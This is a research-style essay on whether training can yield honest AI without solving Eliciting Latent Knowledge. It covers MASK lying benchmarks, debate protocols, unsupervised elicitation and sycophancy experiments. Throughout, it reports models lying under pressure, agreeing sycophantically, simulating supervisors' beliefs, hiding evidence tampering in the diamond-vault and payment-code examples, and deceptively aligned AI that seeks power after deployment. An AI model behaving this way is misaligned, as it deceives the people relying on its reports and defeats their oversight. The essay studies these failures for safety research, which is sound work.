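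The result is correct, but Mason and Anand use "honesty" to mean something closer to truthfulness, with the added duty of recognising when there is nothing to report. The result is not about honesty in the sense of saying what one believes. A model with no evidence about Dr Yamamoto can still sincerely report its best guess, and it will be wrong in one of the two cases because it lacks information.

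Their second theorem is closer to the critics' argument. It assumes the model can read documents from which it could tell the two cases apart. The supervisor sees only the model's text and can check an answer only if the check takes fewer resources than a fixed limit. When a check would exceed that limit, the supervisor sees the same thing whether the answer is true or invented, and so gives the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that no learning method can teach the model to give the answer when it is true and decline when it isn't.

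This version makes premise 2 more realistic, because a question can be uncheckable just because checking it takes too much work. But the conclusion is too strong. Because the rewards on hard-to-check questions are identical, the model cannot use them to learn to tell the cases apart. It may still have learned to do so elsewhere, for example from easily checked questions where supervisors penalised it for answering when its documents contained nothing relevant. The proof does not address whether the model would carry that habit over to the hard-to-check questions, which is a matter of easy-to-hard generalisation. Mason and Anand also say that they are concerned with checking the answers of models already in use, not with training, where people can spend as long as they like on an example.

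One practical reason not to rely on a model's account of itself is that its stated confidence can be misleading. Researchers asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers, then calculated how often a correct answer came with more confidence than an incorrect one. Chance would give 50%, but the models scored between 28% and 36%, so they tended to be more confident in their incorrect answers. A measure taken from the models' own computation, of how evenly they spread probability over possible next words, did better, at about 76%.

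That result suggests one way round premise 2, since supervisors who see more than the text may be able to give feedback on more than the text. Friedl and colleagues likewise limit their result to training that depends only on the agent's behaviour, and suggest that methods for reading a model's internals could supply the missing feedback.

### What "may" means in the theorem

The critics' argument depends on premise 4, which Theorem 5.2 supports only in a limited sense. The theorem shows that training may produce the wrong reporter, but not how likely that is. The same reasoning shows that training may also produce the right one.

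Friedl and colleagues also use "indifferent" in a weaker sense than the word suggests. They call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. A method that in fact always produced an honest AI would therefore count as indifferent until the developers found this out. The theorem shows that developers cannot tell which kind of AI they have from good training performance alone, so they need other evidence.

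Many rules fit the labels, and a network's design, its starting point and the length of training all affect which one it learns. Christiano and colleagues hope that translating what the AI knows is the most natural way for it to answer, but in an appendix they give a reason to worry. An AI that predicts the world has to predict people, so it probably contains a good model of how they think, and a reporter could reuse that model to work out what the supervisor would believe. This seems especially relevant to language models, which learn mostly by predicting what people write.

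Developers can also try to change these tendencies. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, proposes showing a model many standards of oversight during training, from poor to good, in the hope that it can then answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. Researchers can study whether such methods work by training models on easy questions and testing them on hard ones whose answers the researchers know.

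Somebody could therefore accept all four premises and still expect to build an honest AI. Suppose experiments showed that a training method produced the direct translator 95 times out of 100. Premise 4 would still be true, because success would not be guaranteed, but most attempts would meet the honesty target. To show that the target is out of reach, the critics would need evidence that training usually favours something like the human simulator.

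The argument is much harder to reject if the goal is worst-case honesty, meaning that the training method must produce an honest AI however learning shapes its mind. ELK, strictly stated, requires almost exactly that, so requiring worst-case honesty more or less means requiring a solution to ELK by definition.

The Alignment Research Center says in its contest announcement that the situations in which its strategies fail may or may not come up in practice. Christiano and colleagues report that people who are optimistic about alignment tend to hold one of two views. Some think ELK will turn out to be easy, even for very intelligent AI, perhaps because training on questions with known answers will generalise well. Others think it will be a serious problem only for superintelligent AI, and that people can manage with weaker systems until those systems help find a solution. Neither group thinks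 it would be acceptable for powerful AI to hide basic facts from people indefinitely.

### Does the reward have to be perfect?

A shorter argument for the critics' conclusion does not involve the two reporters. The obvious way to train an honest AI is to reward it whenever it accurately reports a belief. To do this, the supervisor must be able to tell whether a report matches the AI's belief, and a supervisor who can do that has already solved ELK.

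Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the comments on *Article review: Discovering latent knowledge (Burns, Ye et al.)* that a perfect reward signal is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving ELK. An AI might still learn to connect what it knows to what it says even if supervisors rewarded truthful answers only occasionally and were right only most of the time. He saw nothing in existing knowledge of training that rules this out.

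His correspondent replied that rewarding fewer answers doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose supervisors check one answer in a hundred and multiply its reward by a hundred. The AI's incentives are the same on average, and the supervisors still have to judge the answers they check. If they check only easy questions, the AI may learn to be accurate about simple facts and make up everything else. To avoid that, the sample has to represent all the questions, including those that nobody can check.

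Turner's answer concerned how training works. In proximal policy optimisation, a common training algorithm, the system learns an estimate V of how much reward to expect from each point onwards. It then credits each step with

A = R + γV(next) − V(now),

where R is the reward received at that step and γ is a number, usually close to 1, that discounts later rewards. If rewards are rare, R is zero at almost every step, so most of the credit comes from the learned estimates. Turner concluded that the AI is not a direct product of its reward, and that nobody should assume it will learn to exploit every mistake that supervisors make.

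The formula supports this only up to a point. If γ is 1, the V terms cancel when the credit for all the steps in an answer is added up, leaving the total reward minus the reward predicted at the start. The reward still determines the credit for the answer as a whole, and V is itself an estimate of that reward, including the supervisors' predictable mistakes. So a wrong label still has an indirect effect.

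Turner's broader claim goes further than his example. Friedl and colleagues support his view that perfect feedback during training is not sufficient for honesty, because their Theorem 5.2 shows that a dishonest AI is still possible with such feedback. Their Theorem 5.1 seems to contradict his view that perfect feedback is not necessary, since it shows that predictable mistakes in the feedback always lead to dishonesty. But that theorem holds only for agents that are optimal for the reward, and Turner disputes that trained networks are anything like that.

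His correspondent might answer that a solution to ELK has to work in the worst case. Turner anticipated this and said it was still unclear why a perfect reward would be the only way to get one. His reply seems right, and it defeats the shorter argument. The numbered argument still holds, because it is consistent with honesty coming from something other than a perfect reward. Its point is that developers don't yet have grounds to be sure that honesty will come from something else.

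### How an honesty target differs from ELK

Even a sound argument that honesty requires solving ELK would be incomplete without specifying which version of ELK. ARC's version limits the resources an honest system may use, and a developer who wants an honest AI need not accept that limit.

A firm might, for example, accept a code reviewer that costs ten times as much to train if it could trust the result. It could spend the money on better labels, with several engineers and AI assistants studying each program for weeks. This would make many more questions checkable and reduce predictable mistakes. The firm still would not know how the reviewer behaves on programs that no one can check, but the extra spending would weaken the ARC counterexamples that depend on the limit on cost.

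An honest AI could also decline to answer. People can often act safely on a refusal, such as by holding back any change to the payment system that the reviewer won't vouch for. ELK, as Christiano and colleagues define it, requires an answer every time, and the definition of honesty that Friedl and colleagues use does not account for refusals. But Mason and Anand require the model to refuse when a question has no answer.

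Allowing the AI to refuse helps only if it refuses in the right cases. The engineer feels sure that the payment code is fine, so a human simulator would vouch for it. Training the AI to say "I don't know" whenever she would be unsure doesn't help, because the dangerous cases are those in which she is confident and wrong. Something else has to prompt the refusal, such as a sign that the code is unlike anything in the training examples. Noticing that code is unusual may well be easier than explaining what is wrong with it, but the AI would then also refuse to vouch for a lot of unusual code that works.

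In other ways, an honesty target requires more than ELK. ARC's questions are about the outside world, such as where the diamond is, but people who want an honest AI also hope to ask about its plans. A reporter that always told the truth about diamonds and cameras would satisfy ELK, but its developers could still be unsure whether to believe its answer to "are you planning to disempower us?" They could ask it what would happen if they let the AI carry out a particular plan, and that might be enough to stop a dangerous one. But this works only for plans they know about, and an AI's intentions also affect what it would do later, in situations nobody has thought to ask about.

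## Worst-case, average-case and behavioural honesty

Suppose a firm says its AI code reviewer is honest. The firm might mean that the reviewer passed a set of tests (behavioural honesty), that it rarely misleads the engineers who use it (average-case honesty), or that the training method could not have produced a dishonest reviewer (worst-case honesty). These claims cover very different ranges of AIs and situations.

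A training method has worst-case honesty only if every AI it could produce is honest. Friedl and colleagues use a definition that is just as strict about situations. It requires all of an agent's answers to be honest under every possible change of circumstances, so a code reviewer that would lie only about programs nobody will ever write is still dishonest.

Average-case honesty means that a method usually produces AIs that are honest in the situations where people usually use them. It allows for some failures, such as an occasional training run that produces a dishonest code reviewer, or a reviewer that misreports its beliefs about one program in 1,000. But what is usual depends on the population considered, and a reviewer that is honest about software for online shops may not be honest about aircraft software.

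Behavioural honesty means only that a model answers honestly on a given set of tests, where the examiner knows the truth or what the model believes. If examiners plant 50 bugs in a piece of code and a model reviewing it reports all 50, the model is behaviourally honest on that test, whatever process produced its answers.

| Kind of honesty | What it needs | What could show it | Does it presuppose ELK? |
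|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | A training method that produces an honest AI however learning goes | A proof, or an argument that survives a determined search for counterexamples | Yes, almost by definition |
| Average-case | Training that in practice carries honesty over to the questions people will ask, including uncheckable ones | Repeated training runs, and tests on representative questions whose answers only the examiners know | No, though a solution to ELK would provide it |
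| Behavioural | Honest answers on the chosen tests | The test results | No |

No number of honest answers can establish worst-case honesty, because a single lie on an untested question would refute it. Sampling can tell people more about the average case. If examiners drew 3,000 questions at random from ordinary use and found no lies, they could be 95% confident that the AI lied in fewer than one in 1,000 answers. This works only for questions on which they would recognise a lie. To extend the result to questions they can't check, they would have to assume that the AI answers those just as honestly, and the sample gives no direct evidence of that.

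### Imitation and purposeful lying

An AI may call faulty payment code correct because the engineer would call it correct. The human simulator does this without aiming to deceive anyone. Another AI may lie in the ordinary sense, calling the same code correct because it wants the bug to stay. The liar that most worries Christiano and colleagues is a "deceptively aligned" AI, which earns high reward in training but seeks power once deployed.

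The two AIs can be impossible to tell apart in training. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about AIs that match the evaluator's verdicts follows from a more general result. By that result, an indifferent training method may equally produce an AI with any other goal that leads to the right behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere, such as taking control of the firm's servers. Christiano and colleagues expect the techniques that solve ELK to also help against deceptively aligned AI, because in both cases developers must make training produce an honest AI rather than a dishonest one that scores equally well.

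But the two AIs differ in when they give false answers. The imitator goes wrong where its supervisor would, so better supervision in training makes it more accurate. Examiners can also expose it by planting a bug that the engineer could not find, since it will say the code is correct. A purposeful liar may guess that the examiners planted the bug and report it, but in real use it gives false answers where they serve its purpose. Those occasions may be rare, but they may also matter most.

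An AI that imitates its supervisors' answers is a counterexample to worst-case honesty if training could produce it, and so is a purposeful liar. Imitation also threatens average-case honesty wherever people often ask questions that the supervisors would get wrong, but behavioural tests can detect it only if the examiners know more than the supervisors did. A purposeful liar that waits for a rare opportunity could be honest on average and still do great harm. It also has a reason to pass tests, so honest behaviour in them is only weak evidence that an AI isn't a purposeful liar.

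### How MASK measures lying

The MASK benchmark tests behavioural honesty by comparing a model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question. Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times to establish what the model believes, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers don't agree, they record that the model has no belief. A second language model extracts the claim about the fact from each response, and a program compares the claims.

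Some prompts pressure the model by asking it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, make up statistics or write disinformation. In others, the model has already told a falsehood and has to choose whether to stand by it. Others give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. In this last group, the researchers don't need to ask for the model's belief, because the facts are in the prompt.

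Among ten leading models of the time, Grok 2 lied most often, on 63% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, on 26.6%. GPT-4o lied on 44.5%. Every model in the full results gave an explicitly honest answer less than half the time.

Ren and colleagues also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted how often a model lied at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of prompts in a single run, and on 42.1% at least once in ten runs. If every run had carried an independent 26.6% chance of a lie, the second figure would have been about 95%. The model therefore tended to lie repeatedly on the same prompts, and reliably avoided lying on many of the others.

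The researchers checked the method in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its role after it had answered and asked whether it had lied. Its answers matched the automatic result in 83.6% of the cases the method had marked as clearly honest or clearly dishonest. This level of agreement is good enough to distinguish a model that lies 60% of the time from one that lies 30% of the time, but not a model that lies 4% of the time from one that lies 6% of the time.

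### What the scores show

Newer models now score near the top of the scale. Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark, ranks models by the percentage of 500 private examples on which they do not lie. On its *MASK* leaderboard, updated in September 2025, the top score was 96.13%. Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) scored 95.33%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking scored 72.27%. A later version, Scale Labs' *MASK*, has a top score of 96.28%, which is within the margin of error of the earlier one. The blog post *Smarter models lie less* concludes that the benchmark is nearly saturated.

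The post also objects to the score itself, because a model can raise it by being evasive or inconsistent. Scale Labs says that roughly 25–35% of responses are evasive or show no belief, so a model that scores 95% may be openly honest on only 60–70% of examples. In the original results, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest lying rate, at 13.1%. It was openly honest on only 13.9% of examples, and on the other 73% it either evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict.

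Some evasions also mislead. Ren and colleagues acknowledge in their announcement of MASK that they mark lies of omission as evasion, although such lies still manipulate what the user believes. If an engineer asks about the payment code and gets a long, accurate account of its formatting, MASK would not count that answer as a lie.

Developers now use the benchmark to make claims about safety. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) measures deception by the rate at which the model lies on MASK, and reports that training for honesty lowers it. According to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI had earlier set a limit of 50% for this rate, and a week later it announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI justified this by saying it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general-purpose assistant.

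That explanation is partly right about average behaviour. Few programmers ask a coding model for a misleading press statement, so a model that lies often on MASK may not lie often about code. But then a good score isn't evidence that a model is honest about code either, and people who rely on a coding model need to know whether it will admit that its code doesn't work.

Results from 2026 are hard to compare with older ones. xAI used a modified version of MASK for its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists a test called "MASK-Rectified". A change in the lying rate between cards could come from the model or from the test.

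Even the original scores don't estimate how often a model lies in ordinary use. The pressure prompts were written to make seven particular models lie, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the early rates are probably much higher than everyday ones. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, as *Smarter models lie less* points out. The first error overstates everyday lying and the second understates it, and nobody can tell from the score how large either one is.

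### Why MASK cannot reach uncheckable questions

The method assumes that a model says what it believes when nobody is pressuring it. This assumption is an obstacle to using the method on questions the researchers can't check, even though they don't need to know the truth to see that a model has contradicted itself.

For ordinary facts, it is reasonable to assume that a model's neutral answers reflect what it has learned. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's neutral answers were accurate on 82.2% of examples, which would be hard to explain otherwise. When a question's answer can't be checked, nobody can measure accuracy this way, so the neutral answer is as doubtful as the answer given under pressure.

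Suppose the code reviewer is a human simulator. It says yes when asked neutrally whether the payment code is correct, because the engineer would. It says yes again when a manager who wants to launch the shop that afternoon asks the same question. The two answers agree, so MASK records an honest response, although the AI has detected the bug. A purposeful liar that wanted to hide the bug would also say yes both times. MASK can catch a model that changes its answer under pressure, but it would miss both of these models.

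Ren and colleagues did not design the test for such cases. They used only facts that people can verify and left out disputed and subjective matters. They define a lie as a statement that the speaker means others to believe, but they build this intention into the scenarios instead of testing for it. In most scenarios, a user or company stands to gain from the falsehood, and the model goes along with it. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of whether a model will deceive people on someone else's behalf than of whether it has its own reasons to deceive them.

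### When an AI picks the best-looking plan

A reporter can be honest on average and still fail badly when an AI searches for plans. Suppose the AI that runs the diamond vault considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 secretly tamper with the evidence. The tampering plans look best, because a plan that controls the camera can show people whatever they most want to see. A reporter examines every plan and has a 99% chance of catching each one that tampers, and the AI discards any plan the reporter flags.

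If someone picked a plan at random, the chance of getting a tampering plan that the reporter had missed would be 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, which most people would be happy with.

But the AI picks the plan that looks best among those the reporter doesn't flag, and the tampering plans look better than all the others. If the reporter's errors are independent, the chance that it catches all 100 tampering plans is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The other 63% of the time, it misses at least one, and the AI picks a tampering plan. With the same reporter and the same plans, picking at random fails only one time in 10,000.

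A better reporter helps, but a wider search can cancel the gain. If the reporter catches each tampering plan with 99.99% probability, the chance that any of the 100 slips through falls to 1%. If the AI then searches more widely and finds 10,000 tampering plans, the chance returns to 63%. To keep the risk constant, the reporter's miss rate has to fall as fast as the number of tampering plans rises.

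The example assumes that the tampering plans look best. If they looked no better than the rest, the AI would choose a missed tampering plan only about once in 10,000 times, as in the random draw. The danger comes from searching for plans that look good, so an AI that only answers an engineer's questions about code that other people wrote poses much less risk.

The 63% figure also depends on the errors being independent, which they probably would not be. Suppose the 100 plans use only ten different tricks, with ten plans using each, and the reporter either recognises a trick or misses every plan that uses it. Then it has ten chances to fail instead of 100, and the chance that it misses at least one plan is 9.6%. If it either catches all 100 plans or misses all of them, the chance is 1%, which could happen if training had a 1% chance of producing a human simulator. The risk on any one decision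 is then much lower than 63%, but an owner who got the bad reporter would still have that reporter for every later decision.

Correlation can also make things worse. Suppose the reporter always catches 99 of the 100 tampering plans and always misses the other, which relies on physics that nobody understands. It still catches 99% of them, but now the AI finds the missed plan every time. A human simulator's errors would tend to follow this pattern, because it misses the plans that fool people, and the search ranks those plans highest.

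Correlation also affects how much a second reporter would help. If its errors were independent of the first one's, both would miss a given tampering plan only once in 10,000 times, and the chance of failure would drop from 63% to 1%. But if developers had trained both reporters on labels from the same people, both might miss the same plans, and the second would add little.

To measure average-case honesty for such an AI, examiners should therefore test the reporter on the plans that the search selects. They could let the AI search for plans that get past the reporter, then investigate those plans by independent means. This would give a much more realistic failure rate than a random sample would, but would still miss any tampering that the examiners couldn't uncover themselves.

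## AI assistance and generalisation for questions supervisors cannot check

People who want to train an honest AI without solving ELK have two main replies to the critics. One is to use AI to help supervisors evaluate answers, so that they can check more questions. The other is to train on the questions supervisors can already check and hope that honesty generalises to the rest. Developers could combine the two, using AI assistance to get better labels and relying on generalisation for the questions supervisors still can't check.

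### Debate between AIs

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a form of AI assistance called debate. Two AIs argue about an answer, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner as much as it penalises the loser. The judge may be unable to answer the original question, but she only has to rule on the last point in dispute.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One AI writes a change to a program, and another reviews it and claims that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The writer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which relies on an external library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the firm uses a different version. The judge can check which version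 the firm uses without reading the rest of the program.

Debate would also help with the faulty payment code, because a reviewer with an incentive to win would point the engineer to the bug.

The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with little time can decide questions far harder than any she could answer alone. But the proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real AIs don't, and a dishonest debater can take advantage of this.

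### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts that neither side can settle. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, and in support she splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor.

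The honest debater knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but he can't tell which. Whichever range he challenges, the dishonest debater splits it into ten again, until they are arguing about a single number. That number is almost certainly not a factor, so the judge does the division and rules for her.

In the obfuscated arguments problem, a debater defends a false claim with an argument of many steps, and neither side can tell which step is wrong. Beth Barnes, whom Filan (2021) interviewed about how people behave in debates, described the problem in 2020 after it came up in experiments. In a debate between two AIs, one could defend a faulty program by claiming that each of its thousand parts works, when neither AI can tell which part fails.

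A solution from 2024 requires the debater to write out a complete argument that a person could check. An honest debater can then win without enormous effort, but a coding AI would have to document why every piece of its program works and answer every plausible objection. This gives up much of the appeal of debate, which is that the judge looks at only a small part of the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

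Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the two debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and breaks the case for it into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, only estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She then breaks that claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates their probabilities. Alice's score rises the more Bob's new probabilities imply that his old one was wrong in the direction she named, and falls if she named the wrong direction. In the last round, a person judges the claim directly.

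Bob can now win the argument about the large number without finding a factor. He knows that one of Alice's ten claims is probably false, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim she picks is probably true, and if it is, Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that claim into ten more, he spreads his remaining doubt over them and is off by about one point on each. Alice earns little from errors this small. She also earns little at the start of the debate, when her reward depends on how closely her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

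The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the depth of the argument, meaning how many times Alice breaks claims down, and let ρ measure how much a small error in the parts can affect the conclusion. An honest Alice who can answer every smaller claim earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however Bob plays. And for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average reward to roughly

(share of her answers that are correct) × 1/ρ^(d+1).

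An Alice who is right 60% of the time therefore earns at most about 60% of the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice, and training that increases her reward should make her answers more accurate. In the proof, Bob needs more computation than Alice, but only by a bounded amount.

The condition on ρ is called stability. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to undo the majority. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority disappears is at most 20%, even if the errors tend to occur together. The conclusion is at most four times as likely to be wrong as each part, so ρ is 4. An argument in which ten steps must all be right has a ρ of 10, since with a 10% chance of error in each step, the conclusion could be certain to be wrong.

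Stability affects how much training is needed, because developers must run on the order of ρ^d debates before Alice learns much from the rewards. At depth three, that is 64 debates for the drug argument and 1,000 for the ten-step argument. Alice may also lose if she knows only unstable arguments for a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest that debaters could instead prove mathematical claims in a form a computer can check.

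The proof is far from a practical training method. The bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of claims at each step, and for ten claims it includes a factor of about a billion. The procedure that constructs Bob also needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a Bob who is nearly as good. A second theorem shows that Alice will be right on more than 95% of questions if training reaches the right equilibrium and the assumptions almost never fail. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of three, each assumption can fail on only about one question in 25,600. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

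The proof assumes the person judges the last round correctly. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that people who check AI answers with AI help can make systematic errors, and they reanalyse earlier work that had seemed to show a benefit from a simple form of help. An AI could learn to predict such errors, which is the condition for dishonesty in Friedl and colleagues' theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list these errors among the open problems, along with debaters hiding information in the wording of their claims.

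Experiments on debate have mostly used language models as both debaters and judges, and some have found that debate makes judgements more accurate. The blog post *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a newer test on coding and logic puzzles, chosen because a program could check the answers. A critic looks at a proposed answer and tells the judge whether it agrees. A commenter objected that this isn't really a debate, since nobody rewards the critic for defeating its opponent, and the researchers conceded the point. The test provides little evidence about obfuscation because the critic has no reason to mislead anyone.

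### Knowledge without an argument

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues said that debate and similar methods would not solve ELK in the worst case, even if every other problem with them were solved. They argued that, as in the AlphaFold example, training might give an AI knowledge that would take far too many resources to turn into explanations people could follow.

This objection applies to the prover-estimator theorem, which assumes that the AI can judge every smaller claim in some argument for its answer. An AI that knows the diamond is gone but can't judge the claims leading to that conclusion doesn't meet this assumption.

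Another problem is that the theorem defines the right answer as the one implied by a person's judgements of all the individual steps. If a thief uses physics that nobody understands, each step may look fine to a person, and together the steps may imply that the diamond is safe. An AI trained by debate could then learn to say that it is safe, even if its predictor has modelled the theft correctly. The AI would be simulating a person with a great deal of help, which for most questions is much better than simulating an unaided person. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the AI's knowledge goes beyond anything such help could explain.

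Brown-Cohen and colleagues' results are about the average case, and they don't claim to solve the worst case. They say they believe an average-case analysis is necessary, and they present debate as one component of a safety strategy that still has many gaps. The blog post *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* questions whether competitiveness, which ARC's reply requires, is really the main objection to debate. It guesses that Christiano and colleagues care about competitiveness because it matters more in the real world than in the vault story.

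A later Alignment Research Center post considers another form of assistance, in which an AI designs new sensors or experiments that would reveal tampering, though the researcher who wrote it thinks there are counterexamples to this as well. The post also describes the hope that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering, perhaps because both exploit similar facts about the sensors. An AI that had learned to report visible tampering might then generalise to reporting hidden tampering, without help from anyone who understood it.

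### Learning from easier questions and weaker teachers

Researchers had tested this hope on language models before anyone proved the theorems about ELK. In easy-to-hard experiments, they trained a model on questions with reliable answers and tested it on harder ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites several successes, including a method that learned to recognise truth using simple statements and then worked on harder multiple-choice questions.

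In weak-to-strong experiments, a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one, which stands in for a fallible human supervisor. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes experiments from 2023 in which the strong model corrected some but not all of its teacher's mistakes. It did better when it was first trained on unlabelled text related to the task. One explanation is that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. If the strong model already has a concept of the right answer, applying it may be simpler than learning exactly where the teacher goes wrong.

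This is a reason to doubt that training will produce the human simulator whenever supervisors make mistakes. But a strong model may find human mistakes much easier to predict than a weak model's, because it has read an enormous amount of human writing.

### Labels without human answers

Developers could avoid teaching an AI to copy people's mistakes by training it without any human labels, an approach called unsupervised elicitation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) describes one such method, internal coherence maximisation. It starts with a model that has learned only to predict text, and searches for a set of labels that fit together according to that model.

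The score for a set of labels is

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α is a weight that the researchers choose. Mutual predictability is high if the model can confidently guess each label from all the others. Contradictions are cases such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. The method labels a few examples at random, usually eight, then adds or revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

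Wen and colleagues give an example with two pairs of statements about which of two actions is more harmless. The first pair compares lying with honesty, and the second compares cheating on a program's tests with writing correct code. The statements in each pair are opposites, so only one can be true. Labels that favour honesty and cheating fit together badly because they follow no single idea of harmlessness. Labels that favour lying and cheating are more consistent, but they conflict with what the model has learned about the word "harmless". The best-scoring labels favour honesty and correct code.

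On a test of common misconceptions, a model trained on such labels was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 92.0% when trained on the true answers. On school mathematics, it scored 77.0%, compared with 78.1% when trained on the true answers. On judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, it scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% when trained on ordinary human labels.

In the test most relevant to ELK, the model judged which of two blog posts a man had written. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers knew the answers, but five people guessing from the text were right only about 60% of the time. Using its own labels, the model was right about 80% of the time, almost as often as when it used the true answers. An AI that simulated those five people would have scored about 60%, so in this case the method elicited answers that human labellers would often have got wrong.

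The method can't elicit every concept. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem has to do with the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the same point, showing that a model can improve in this way if what it learned in its original training closely approximates the process that produced the data. For ELK, this means the method works if truth is the pattern that the model finds most natural in the data. Christiano and colleagues worry that the model may find some other pattern more natural, such as what people would believe.

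### When another pattern stands out more than truth

Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when the data contain such patterns. They argue that earlier tests were too easy because no other feature stood out more than truth, true and false examples were equally common, and every question had a definite answer. They built datasets without these advantages to test unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods. Some methods prompted a model with examples, and others used probes, which read answers from the model's internal activity. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger.

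In one dataset, the model had to say which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was better, and the prompt added that a professor favoured a particular answer. The professor was no more likely to be right than wrong, but most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Superficial features had less effect. Extra exclamation and question marks in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a different verb tense by less than two. The professor's influence is worrying for anyone hoping to avoid human simulators, since a tendency to go along with an authority is close to a tendency to say what people believe.

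Another dataset contained statements by politicians. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

The researchers also trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. They measured how often each method rated a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, where guessing would give 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which was not trained on these sequences, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the larger of two models but 0.67 with the smaller. A firm training a code reviewer would face the same imbalance, because most of the code it collects is harmless.

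The last dataset mixed mathematics with claims about political values, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the values, but the methods were about equally confident about both. This affects whether people could rely on an honest AI to decline a question it can't answer.

Canavan and colleagues then tried combining several probes, and pairing unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard training. These combinations sometimes did better, but none was reliable. The researchers didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, which might do better. In place of internal coherence maximisation, they used a related method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found to be about as accurate.

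Still, the failures show that none of these methods is honest in the worst case, since each goes wrong on data that somebody has built. Successes in other experiments couldn't have established worst-case honesty. The researchers worry most that failures would go unnoticed. They could measure these failures because they knew the answers, but someone using such a method to detect AIs that break the law in ways people can't see would have no answers to check against.

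### Describing a better evaluator

Evaluation-conditioned training still uses imperfect feedback, but each training example includes a description of the evaluator who judged it. When the model is in use, developers specify a better evaluator than any described in training and hope the model answers to that evaluator's standard. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports two small experiments.

In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open language model from Meta, on politically slanted responses to political prompts, each labelled with its slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then tested the model with a label it had never seen, "unbiased", and asked an AI grader whether it treated opposing views evenly. It did so for 64.8% of the pairs of prompts, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same responses without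 labels. A model trained with random labels scored 49.4%, so the extra words alone didn't help. Llama scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels undid only part of the damage from the slanted data. The researchers treat the figures as a rough guide because the grader and the model that wrote the training responses came from the same family.

The other experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. A user gave an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, had to say whether the answer was right. The reward for correcting a wrong answer was always 1. The reward for agreeing with one varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label expressed this as a "suggestibility" of 33% to 100%. When the researchers set the label to 0% in testing, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9%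 without labels.

The training runs behind this average differed greatly. In six of the nine, the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it remained sycophantic. A one-in-three failure rate is high even for average-case honesty, unless developers can tell which runs have failed.

The test was also easier than it looks. Below a label of about 67%, the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer was less than 1, so correcting the user earned a higher reward. The model could therefore correct the user at 0% by continuing to do what training had rewarded at 40% or 50%. The rewards also depended on whether the sum was right, which the researchers knew. In the cases ELK concerns, no supervisor knows the answer, and no evaluator in training would have rewarded the model for reporting what people can't see.

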